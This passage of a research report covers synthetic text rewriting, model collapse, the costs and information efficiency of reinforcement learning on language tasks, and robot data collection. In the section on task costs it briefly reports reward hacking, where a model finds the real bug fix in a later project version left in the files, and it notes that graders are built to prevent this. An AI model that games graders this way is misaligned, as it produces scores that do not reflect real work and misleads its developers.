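The study's other experiment is closer to the situation of a developer who has used up the available text and has no stronger model to borrow from. Roberts and colleagues allowed themselves only 5 billion tokens of natural text. They trained models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, and for each one they built a rewriter of the same size by training it once on the same 5 billion tokens. A newly pretrained model does not reliably follow instructions, so they also trained each rewriter on 1,000 documents' worth of sample rewrites from a stronger model, GLM-5.2. These samples totaled only 7 million tokens, which limits how much outside knowledge they could have passed on.

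At every model size, models trained partly on rewrites beat the best run on natural text alone. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best mixture was 13 percent rewrites when the training budget equaled three passes over the natural text, and 71 percent when it equaled 24. At the largest budget, the best mixture contained around 58 billion tokens of rewrites and slightly under five passes over the natural text. The model trained on it reached a loss of about 1.16 bits per byte, compared with 1.51 after 24 passes over the natural text alone. Some of that gap comes from training the natural-text run for too long, since its loss had reached 1.24 before it began to overfit.

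A model can learn from its own rewrites of text it has already read, even though they add few facts. The new wording makes memorisation harder, so the model can train on the same content for longer. In the fitted formula, this effect accounts for all of the rising share of rewrites for the 1-billion-parameter model. At the other three sizes, rewrites also lowered the floor. Roberts and colleagues had tuned their training settings on a small model with a different data budget, so better settings for repeated text, such as those Kim and colleagues developed, might narrow the gap.

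Home-made rewrites were less useful for factual questions. On a set of question-answering tests, natural text alone was best for the 3-billion-parameter model until the budget exceeded six passes, and for the 550-million-parameter model at all but one budget. Roberts and colleagues show that small rewriters make mistakes, including wrong arithmetic, invented details and, in one biology text, a claim that contradicts the source. Even SmolLM2 added a founding year that was not in the source when it rewrote a page about an African development programme. Nobody measured how common such errors were in these datasets, and a lower average loss does not rule them out.

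### When to reread and when to paraphrase

A developer short of text can use extra computing power to train on the same text repeatedly or to paraphrase it into new training text. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (July 2026), Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis compared the two methods by estimating how many fresh tokens each would replace. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and used SmolLM2 to write up to 16 paraphrases of each document. With both methods, each additional token was worth less than the one before, and the total gain approached a ceiling.

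They fitted that ceiling as K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ, where D counts only the fresh tokens. K sets the scale, and both exponents are negative, so the ceiling falls as models grow and as they get more text per parameter. It falls much faster for paraphrasing (ρ = −1.52, σ = −1.30) than for rereading (ρ = −0.42, σ = −0.41). At 20 tokens per parameter, their constants give these maximum gains, as multiples of the original text:

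| Parameters | Most that rereading can add | Most that paraphrasing can add |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 14 | 35 |
| 100 million | 8 | 7 |
| 600 million | 4 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 |

Paraphrasing text and rereading it work about equally well for a model with 94 million parameters. Smaller models gain more from paraphrasing, and larger ones gain more from rereading unless text is scarce. At 600 million parameters, paraphrasing should be the better choice only when there are fewer than about eight tokens of text per parameter. Extrapolating to larger models, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis conclude that paraphrasing stops working at around 7 billion parameters.

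Rewrites clearly helped the 22-billion-parameter model that Roberts and colleagues trained, which is evidence against that limit. Differences between the experiments may explain the conflict. Roberts and colleagues tested their models on 16 varied sources, some of which resemble rewrites more than web pages. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis tested theirs on more documents from the collection they had trained on, where natural text has an obvious advantage. The experiment with 5 billion natural tokens also gave the 3-billion-parameter model fewer than two tokens per parameter, and paraphrasing does relatively well in both studies when text is that scarce. The studies also count computing power differently, because the July study left out what was needed to write the paraphrases.

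Neither study settles the question for a leading developer, because no published experiment here tests a model as large as such a developer's when new text has actually run out. The results do suggest combining repetition with rewriting, since the best mixtures in the 5-billion-token experiment contained several repeats of the natural text as well as rewritten versions of it.

### The reported plateau in synthetic mathematics

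Developers can also combine ideas from several documents instead of restating each document separately. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) selected mathematical web pages, extracted the main concepts and had models write new questions that joined concepts from different pages. Other models wrote the answers. The researchers then continued training existing models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on these questions and answers.

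The study is often cited for finding that the benefits level off near 300 billion tokens, but that figure is a forecast. The largest dataset the researchers trained on had 4.5 billion tokens. With that dataset, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 71.3 percent of questions correctly on a standard test of competition mathematics. The fitted curve predicts 81.6 percent at 300 billion tokens and 83.2 percent at 4 trillion. It also predicts that the 3-billion-parameter model would overtake the larger one by a trillion tokens, which is hard to believe and suggests that the curve is unreliable so far from the data.

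An ordinary scaling law did not fit the results of training on the synthetic examples. The researchers had to add a term for what each model had already learned about mathematics in pretraining. The value of the synthetic examples therefore depended on earlier training, much of it on human text.

### Does training on model-written text make models worse?

Training on generated text could make models worse, rather than just limit their gains. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) warned that each generation of models trained on the output of the last would lose more of the original information, which they called model collapse. Rare content disappears first, and in the later stages the output bears little resemblance to the original data.

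Sampling alone can start the process. Suppose one document in a thousand concerns a rare disease, and a perfect model writes a thousand new documents. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the disease. If that happens, a model trained only on those documents cannot learn about it. Real models also make errors, which the next model may learn.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on a model with 125 million parameters that had been trained further on Wikipedia articles. They used it to generate a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. Errors on real articles increased, but when every generation kept a random 10 percent of the original data, performance degraded only slightly.

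Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that models trained on generated text get worse because the original data is discarded. They trained successive language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. The loss rose with each generation when newly generated stories replaced the previous set, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones. Models still got worse when the researchers increased the amount of generated text but left out the original, so the larger training sets were not the main reason for the difference.

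They also proved this for a simple linear model. If generated data replaces the old data, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If generated data is added to the old data, the error added by generation i shrinks in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the total error remains bounded however many generations follow.

The experiments were less clear-cut than the proof. OpenAI's models had written the stories used as the original data. In a similar test with images of faces, keeping the old data slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

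Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in 28 publications. When an image model's error doubled and then levelled off, one team called this collapse because the error had risen at all, while another said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the children's-story experiments, concluded that the most alarming predictions depend on developers deleting all their earlier data, which developers have no reason to do. They still considered the loss of rare content a real danger.

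Work from 2026 mostly supports the distinction between replacing real data and adding to it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable without real data and that accumulating real data can mitigate it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a similar result for a simplified statistical model, in which keeping even 1 percent of real data changes the outcome. But *Context Collapse* (2026) cites an earlier proof that, under some conditions, as little as 0.1 percent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

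The rewriting experiments show no sign of such a halt at the sizes tested. Roberts and colleagues found that the benefit of a given share of rewrites stayed almost constant across a 3,333-fold range of training compute. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, even the 22-billion-parameter model that Roberts and colleagues trained only on rewrites did not collapse. These experiments cover just one round of rewriting, so they cannot rule out a gradual loss of rare content if each generation of models rewrites the previous generation's rewrites.

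### Why rewriting still needs human text

Keeping old data prevents decline, but *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) argues that accumulating a model's outputs cannot by itself make later models better. Improvement requires information from another source, such as the strong labeller used in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026). In each round, the method generates many candidate questions, selects those that target the current model's weaknesses, and obtains verified answers before training again.

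In rewriting, the information comes from the source document. Niklaus and colleagues stress that every item in their dataset began as a web page, and that they did not just sample a model repeatedly with the same prompt. Roberts and colleagues went further and excluded pages archived from 2023 onwards, to reduce the amount of model-written text in their sources. Rewriting also depends on human text in a second way, because the model that does it had to learn from human text first.

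Rewriting therefore adds to the inherited stock of text without replacing it. This supports the head-start claim, because only a company that already has a large archive can turn it into more training text for little more than the cost of computing. Robotics has a partial counterpart in simulation, which can produce many variations on a recorded movement. Rewriting helps less when the source text is already good, and it cannot supply a fact that was in neither the source nor the rewriter's own training data.

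## Reinforcement learning on language tasks: what it costs and what it needs from text

Reinforcement learning can yield information that rewriting existing text could not, because each score gives some evidence of what works. If a model tries 64 ways of fixing a bug and one passes the tests, that fix need not have appeared in any document. Developers pay for both the task and the computing power to attempt it many times. How much information they get for their money depends on how often the model already succeeds, which depends largely on the text it was trained on.

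### From task to update

A task consists of an instruction and a grader, and usually an environment, the software in which the model acts. In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for Epoch AI's newsletter, some at AI developers and some at the start-ups that supply them with tasks. They explain that in a typical coding task, the environment is a software project with a known bug, the instruction is to fix it, and the grader runs the project's tests. Another environment might be a copy of Airbnb's website, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates.

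The model makes several attempts at each task, which differ because it chooses its tokens partly at random, and the training algorithm compares their scores. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes a widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It calculates an "advantage" for each rollout:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the score of rollout i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the scores in the group of all rollouts on the same task. The algorithm then raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage.

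Suppose a model makes 16 attempts, and the grader gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If four attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one succeeds, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a bigger effect on the model than a common one. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. (The software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the scores from such a group don't improve the model, though the developer has paid for all the attempts. The same is true when every attempt succeeds.

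### What a task costs

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees agreed that a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, though especially complex software engineering tasks can in rare cases cost $20,000. The environment may be a separate expense. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the price of a website copy at about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack. One copy can serve hundreds of tasks. Spread over 300 tasks, the Slack copy would add $1,000 to the cost of each, and the website copy about $67.

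These are selling prices, which can differ from what a task costs to make. Two start-up founders independently said that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a non-exclusive licence.

Much of the expense is skilled labour, and much of that labour goes into the grader. Models often find ways to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In a coding task, for example, the model may look up the real fix in a later version of the project left in the files. One founder said ruling out such tricks takes "many many iterations". Interviewees found it harder to manage the experts and check their work than to hire them.

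A task also stops being useful once models succeed at it reliably, whereas a good web page can help train every new model. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70 percent. Tasks can also be too hard to be useful, so buyers want the model to succeed at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Some tasks that are too hard at first become useful later, after training on easier ones has raised the model's pass rate.

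Existing human text supplies some tasks and graders as well as knowledge, which makes those tasks much cheaper. Textbooks contain plenty of mathematics questions with known answers, which need no environment, and public software projects often come with their own tests. Existing text helps less with office work such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, which Barber and Denain identify as a major area of growth. For that work, developers have to commission both the tasks and imitations of the software.

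Total spending on environments is large but well below spending on computing. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy half a million tasks. They compare this with a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

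### Mechanize's calculation

The best-known argument for expensive tasks comes from Mechanize, a company that sells them and so has an interest in high prices. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the cost of the computing power that each task uses up:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 rollouts = $480

The $15 is what customers then paid for output from xAI's Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues treat this as the true cost of the computing power, because the developer could have sold the output instead. Rollouts on demanding tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens in August 2025, and the researchers expected that to grow fivefold within a year. They also assumed that developers would use each task in five training runs, which brings the total to $2,400. They argue that a developer who spends that much on attempting a task would be foolish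 to save money by buying a bad task. They predicted that within about a year, leading developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task.

Erdil and colleagues wrongly say that the figure of 64 rollouts comes from the training of DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 16 rollouts per question, which lowers the cost to $120 for one run and $600 for five. Other developers may well use more rollouts, since some buyers Barber and Denain interviewed judged tasks by whether one rollout in 64 or 128 succeeds. The $15 price also overstates the cost for a developer that could not have sold that much extra output.

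It also doesn't follow that a task should cost about as much as the computing power spent on it. Expensive computing is a good reason to avoid faulty tasks, but a sound mathematics question copied from a textbook costs little, and that doesn't make it a worse task.

Barber and Denain's interviews took place about halfway through the year the forecast covered. Tasks then usually cost $200 to $2,000, so the most expensive ordinary tasks were approaching the predicted level and most were well below it. These prices are compatible with the forecast but don't confirm it, because prices from early 2026 can't establish what developers were paying by August, let alone by the end of the year. Mechanize's own estimate would also need new inputs by then, because longer rollouts would raise the cost per task and falling computing prices would lower it.

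### Why the starting pass rate matters

On Mechanize's assumptions, a single rollout of 500,000 tokens costs $7.50. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of n attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, and the average cost per success is $7.50/p. For groups of 64:

| Pass rate | Chance of at least one success in 64 attempts | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|
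| 10% | 99.9% | $75 |
| 2% | 73% | $375 |
| 1% | 47% | $750 |
| 0.1% | 6% | $7,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | $75,000 |

The task, the grader and the price of computing are the same in every row. Each success costs 200 times as much for a model that starts with a 0.01 percent success rate as for one that starts at 2 percent, and more than 99 percent of the weaker model's groups contain no success. This calculation underlies Jiang's argument, described earlier, that pretraining on human text pays an "exploration tax" in advance.

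DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental version of DeepSeek-R1, shows how much reinforcement learning can improve a model that already has some ability. DeepSeek's researchers took a model that had only been pretrained and gave it questions with checkable answers, but no worked solutions to imitate. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. If the model had started with a 15.6 percent chance of solving each training question, 93 percent of its first groups of 16 attempts would have contained at least one correct answer.

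The same method did not work on every model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that base models (models that have had pretraining but not yet reinforcement learning) with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful gains. But reinforcement learning can work on a small model. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the result, lists a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi that reached 56.4 percent on the same competition after reinforcement learning on its base model.

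Commercial models are trained on so much text that nobody can say exactly which text gave them a particular skill. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by training small, 100-million-parameter models entirely on artificial arithmetic problems. The problems had the same underlying structure but different stories, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The pretraining data included problems of up to 20 operations with one type of story, but only the simplest, two-operation problems with another. The researchers varied the number of problems with the second type of story, then gave all the models the same reinforcement learning on both types.

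When the rarer story made up none or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to teach the models to solve problems of that type. At 1 percent it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. A model therefore needs some relevant text, though perhaps only a little. It is unclear how this threshold applies to large models, because the experiment does not show whether the share or the absolute amount matters. One percent of this pretraining data was 100 million tokens, whereas 1 percent of a leading model's would be more than 100 billion.

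Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a faulty method if the base model seldom chooses the correct one. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which faulty reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer, so the grader rewards it often enough that training can reinforce it.

Training on web text alone does not always give a model a high enough pass rate for reinforcement learning. For example, people rarely write down every click and command in a long computer task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains that developers therefore add a "mid-training" stage, in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the tasks to come. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, adding such a stage improved results on the hardest problems by 10.8 percent over reinforcement learning alone,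 using the same computing power. Someone has to produce the mid-training text, so the web provides only a partial head start on these tasks.

### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Reinforcement learning clearly makes correct answers more frequent. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets a model solve problems that were previously out of its reach. If it doesn't, human text determines how far a model can get, as well as where it starts.

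*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 roughly measures how many problems the model can solve at all. The models had 7 billion to 32 billion parameters and were tested on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts.

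With so many attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the base model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was properly reasoned. Programming tests, which are almost impossible to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined a model with 1.5 billion parameters that got 29 school mathematics problems wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the improvement from short training runs came from presenting answers in the expected format, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

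These results suggest that much of what reinforcement learning achieves is to find and strengthen solutions that pretraining had already made possible. That is still useful, because someone who wants a reliable answer needs it on the first attempt, not somewhere among 256 attempts.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that pass@256, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts, understates what models learn. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts would almost certainly solve it within 256, so further training on that problem can't improve the measure. That training can make the model repeat its most common solutions and lose others, including rare ones needed for harder problems. In their experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, continuing from 5 to 20 passes over the training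 problems barely changed average accuracy on two hard tests (37.3 to 37.7 percent) but lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

They then tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but more problems became unsolvable. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests.

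That last result is consistent with the rule that a model learns nothing from a group of failures, because the rule applies to GRPO, which scores each attempt relative to its group. Chen and colleagues instead gave every failure a fixed negative score, which makes the wrong answers less likely and other answers more likely. This presumably helps only when the right answer is already among the plausible alternatives.

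Failing 256 times also does not prove that a model cannot solve a problem. A model with a true pass rate of 0.2 percent would fail all 256 attempts 60 percent of the time. This caution applies even more to *KARL* (2026), which describes a model trained to search for information. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the model did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16. But base models in Yue and colleagues' tests often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up, so 16 may be too few to show whether this one would.

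*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examines patterns of activity inside a model during reinforcement learning. Thirteen patterns associated with reasoning were statistically indistinguishable from zero early on but clearly present by the end. There were only a few of these, and the main effect was still to strengthen patterns that the base model already had.

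Both sides may be describing the same process. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a problem takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90 percent of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 38,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training on shorter problems raises its reliability to 99 percent per step, it will succeed 37 percent of the time. The model can then solve a problem it almost never could before, without having learned any new kind of step.

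Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with artificial problems. Reinforcement learning never improved the model's pass@128 on problems with 2 to 10 operations, the lengths it had been pretrained on. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, improved pass@128 by up to 42 percent on those problems and longer ones. Training on problems far beyond the model's ability did not produce such gains.

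A few outside examples can further extend the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a version that added three rounds of help, in each of which a stronger model wrote worked solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of the trained model's ability. Averaged over five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while the version with help raised it by 9.8. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger one on a large scale, can do more still. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists two versions of the same 32-billion-parameter base model. The one trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024, while the one trained only with reinforcement learning scored 47.0 percent.

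Distillation doesn't help a developer that already has the strongest model, so it must get examples from people or from its model's own successes. For such a developer, these experiments suggest that pretraining largely determines which skills reinforcement learning can start from, but combining those skills can take a model well beyond what it could do before. Most of the experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and far less training than leading companies can afford. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer runs would overtake the base model.

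### Learning without human examples

AlphaZero, the chess and Go program, could learn without human games partly because it never faced endless failure. It played against itself, so its opponent was always about as good as it was. Even if both players move at random, one of them wins each game of Go, and the algorithm can reinforce the winner's moves. A model that picks tokens at random has no equally weak opponent to beat. It fails to fix the bug however often it tries, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

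Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, brought some of the advantages of self-play to language models. Their model generates programming puzzles, each made up of a program, an input and an output. It then tries to work out one of the three given only the other two. Running the program shows whether the puzzle is valid and whether the answer is right, so nobody has to write tasks or check solutions.

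The model also earns a reward for setting good puzzles. A puzzle that it always or never solves earns nothing. For any other puzzle, the reward is 1 minus the model's average success rate, so a puzzle that it solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75. This keeps the puzzles at a difficulty the model can learn from, which people who supply tasks find hard to do.

Across mathematics and programming, the resulting model scored on average 1.8 percentage points higher than earlier models trained on human-written questions. The "zero" in the name refers only to the tasks, because Zhao and colleagues started with pretrained models. Larger models gained more: 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. Their earlier training also mattered. In mathematics, a version specialised in code started 3.6 points behind the general version and finished 0.7 points ahead.

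*Absolute Zero* therefore weakens the case for paying $2,000 per task, at least where a computer can generate and check the tasks by itself. Its method helps little with tasks such as preparing a presentation or handling a customer's complaint, where running a program doesn't show whether the work is good.

Silver and Sutton believe that systems will eventually have to learn from such open-ended work by observing its consequences. They worry that human text could limit a system. They suggest that a model trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and would have had to test its ideas against the world to move past them. They propose basing rewards on measurements, such as a user's resting heart rate, a student's exam results or the strength of a new material.

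If Silver and Sutton are right, learning on language tasks would become more like learning in robotics. A test suite can grade thousands of attempts in parallel within minutes, but a fitness plan takes weeks to show results, and a laboratory has to make each new material before anyone can measure its strength. They do not compare the time and work involved, but the equal-footing claim is more plausible for tasks that depend on real-world results than for mathematics or programming.

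A system that starts from human examples can do more than repeat them. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof, the mathematics system that began with human proofs, learned to prove complex theorems in a way quite unlike that of human mathematicians. But a finished proof does not show how much the system's success depended on those examples, on reinforcement learning or on the number of attempts it made. It also does not show whether a system without the examples could have found the same proof.

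### How little each attempt teaches

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that reinforcement learning uses computing power very inefficiently. His essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), written for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compares how much information a model can receive from each token in pre-training and in reinforcement learning.

In pretraining, a model learns from every token. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already predict much of that from the context, which leaves about 3 bits to learn. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail grader, the model gets at most one bit per rollout. Over a 10,000-token rollout, that is 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. Over a million-token rollout, it is about three million times less.

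One bit per rollout is a maximum, reached when the model succeeds half the time. At a pass rate of 2 percent, the average is about 0.14 bits, because the result is nearly always the expected failure. At 0.01 percent, it is about 0.0015 bits. A model with a poor starting point therefore learns less from each attempt and also needs more attempts for each success.

Ord acknowledges that these figures are upper limits and don't measure what a model learns. A grader that gives partial credit can provide more than one bit. Some bits are also worth far more than others, since the outcome of a task matters more to people than the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

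*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* uses that last point to explain why reinforcement learning works so well in practice. Models can improve noticeably in as few as ten training steps, which would be almost impossible in pretraining. The number of bits cannot be what matters most, because training a model to predict every token of its own successful rollouts provides more bits than a single score for each, yet works less well. The essay, which describes itself as speculative, suggests that nearly all the information in a score is about the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting tokens is irrelevant to it. But a few relevant bits can only slightly adjust a model that is already close to succeeding, and could not teach it a language from scratch. On this account, reinforcement learning is efficient because pretraining has already taught the model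 most of what it needs.

It is less clear how quickly the returns diminish as developers spend more. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that using 10,000 times as much computing power for reinforcement learning improves a model as much as letting it use 100 times as much when it answers. He based this partly on charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the charts had few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis. It adds that training methods have probably improved since, and that in one smaller study a better algorithm more than doubled the rate of improvement. The figure of 10,000 is therefore too uncertain to use in a comparison of costs.

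More importantly, Ord expects reinforcement learning to produce great skill in the areas that developers train on, with much less improvement elsewhere. Pretraining on text, by contrast, taught models about thousands of subjects that no developer had chosen, from Ming dynasty politics to fan fiction. Training on Zhao and colleagues' programming puzzles raised two models' mathematics scores by 10.9 and 15.2 points, which is some evidence against Ord's prediction. But mathematics is close to programming, and one founder told Barber and Denain that practice in mathematics carries over poorly to other abilities. If Ord is right, developers who rely on reinforcement learning will have to buy tasks for each new area, after getting breadth almost for free from text.

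## Recording physical skill with robots, wearable devices and human video

Robotics developers never had a stage in which they could get varied data with almost no effort. To teach a robot to handle thousands of different objects, they need recordings of someone or something handling them. An operator can steer a real robot through a task, or a person can do the task by hand while holding or wearing instruments, or film it from their own point of view. Recordings that involve a real robot less tend to cost less per hour, but software has to infer more about what a robot should do.

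### Steering a real robot

In teleoperation, a person steers a robot while it is recorded. Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot* that a model trained on these recordings learns to predict the robot's next action, such as a set of joint angles, from the robot's state and camera images at a given moment. The method's great advantage is that the robot can carry out the recorded actions. But operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, so the recordings are less useful for delicate work.

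The method occupies a robot and a trained person for the whole session. Even ALOHA, a two-armed robot designed to be cheap, costs about $20,000 per station, according to *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026). Over 4,000 hours of use, or about two years of single shifts, that is only $5 an hour. Labour is likely to cost more, because much of a shift produces no usable data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, includes setup, calibration, resetting the scene and rejected recordings among the costs.

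A manager at an unnamed technology company told the journalist Peng Haibin (彭海斌, 2026) that eight hours of work in a laboratory often yield only one hour of useful data. Peng reported the figure in *机器人数据喷涌，但危险的信号也出现了* ("Robot data is gushing out, but danger signs have appeared"), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. At that rate, an operator who costs $10 an hour adds $80 to the cost of each useful hour, before the company pays for the robot, electricity or floor space. This is one person's estimate, though Potter also understands that only a fraction of teleoperation data proves useful. Goldberg's complaint that eight hours of work produce only eight hours of data may therefore overstate how much useful data the work produces.

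Public collections of robot data are therefore small. DROID, a well-known dataset, contains 350 hours of recordings, which fifty people took a year to make, averaging seven hours each. *HumanScale* puts the public supply at roughly 20,000 hours. Companies hold much more. Maniformer, a Chinese data supplier, has more than 200,000 hours of recordings from real robots.

Maniformer's own researchers warn in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) that a recording of a successful attempt can still be bad training data. In one of their experiments, operators could see a block that was outside the robot's view, so they knew which of the robot's two arms to use. A model trained on these recordings chose the correct arm only half the time. When the operators had to find the block through the robot's cameras before reaching for it, the resulting model chose correctly every time.

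Models also copy clumsy movements. When operators took unnecessary detours, the trained models kept about 90 percent of the extra distance. Calibration also matters, since a robot whose joint readings did not match those in its training data failed in all 30 trials.

Better equipment and practice can reduce the time it takes to collect data. In one test, operators used a robot to pick an item off the floor and put it on a table behind the robot. They took a median of 35.7 seconds with hand controllers for every part of the robot, and 16.7 seconds when a headset controlled the base and head and software moved the waist. Over five to seven weeks of practice, six operators went from about 180–400 successful items per working hour to 790–1,030.

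Such improvements may not be enough to keep large collection centres open. In March 2025, a centre with 100 robots opened in Beijing's Shougang Park, with ten mock settings, including car assembly and retail. It aimed to trade more than a million pieces of data a year. By September 2026 it had reportedly stopped operating, and its partner RealMan, a robotics company, had withdrawn. The operator said it was converting the site to work on three-dimensional scene capture and world models, which predict how a scene will change. Peng treats the closure as a warning to similar centres, but does not show that costs caused it. If each robot had produced one hour of useful data a day for 250 days a year, the centre would have produced 25,000 hours a year.

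### Instruments instead of a robot

The closest substitute for a robot is a hand-held copy of its gripper. A person picks things up with it while a camera and sensors record where it goes and how far it opens. A robot with the same kind of gripper can reproduce these movements fairly directly. But the recordings don't include the robot's joint angles, so developers still have to work out whether a particular arm could follow the same path. Other devices, such as gloves and wrist cameras, track people's own hands, whose movements are harder to transfer to a robot.

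Maniformer said in September 2026 that it had collected a million hours of data without robots. Nearly 500,000 hours came from head-mounted cameras on people working with bare hands, and 350,000 came from cameras worn on the hands. Grippers, the most robot-like of the three devices, supplied the least, at nearly 150,000 hours.

The equipment can be very cheap. Topic Queue's newsletter article *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* describes an open design for a head-mounted rig with stereo cameras and motion sensors, whose parts cost less than $200, a hundredth of the price of an ALOHA station. The article also reports that Xiaomi pretrained a model on more than 100,000 hours of gripper recordings, then adapted it using more than 10,000 hours of recordings from various robots.

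In November 2025, the American company Generalist announced a model trained on 270,000 hours of manipulation data from homes, warehouses and workplaces, in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. The company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week and said that robotics was "no longer limited by data".

Generalist reported that its models' errors followed a power law:

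L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

L is the error in predicting the next action on a task after further training on that task. D is the number of recorded movements used in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants that the company fitted for each set of tasks. The formula resembles the data term in the Chinchilla law, so each further improvement takes more data than the last. Generalist found that models with a billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with 7 billion kept improving. It also compared eight pretraining datasets and concluded that quality and diversity mattered more than volume.

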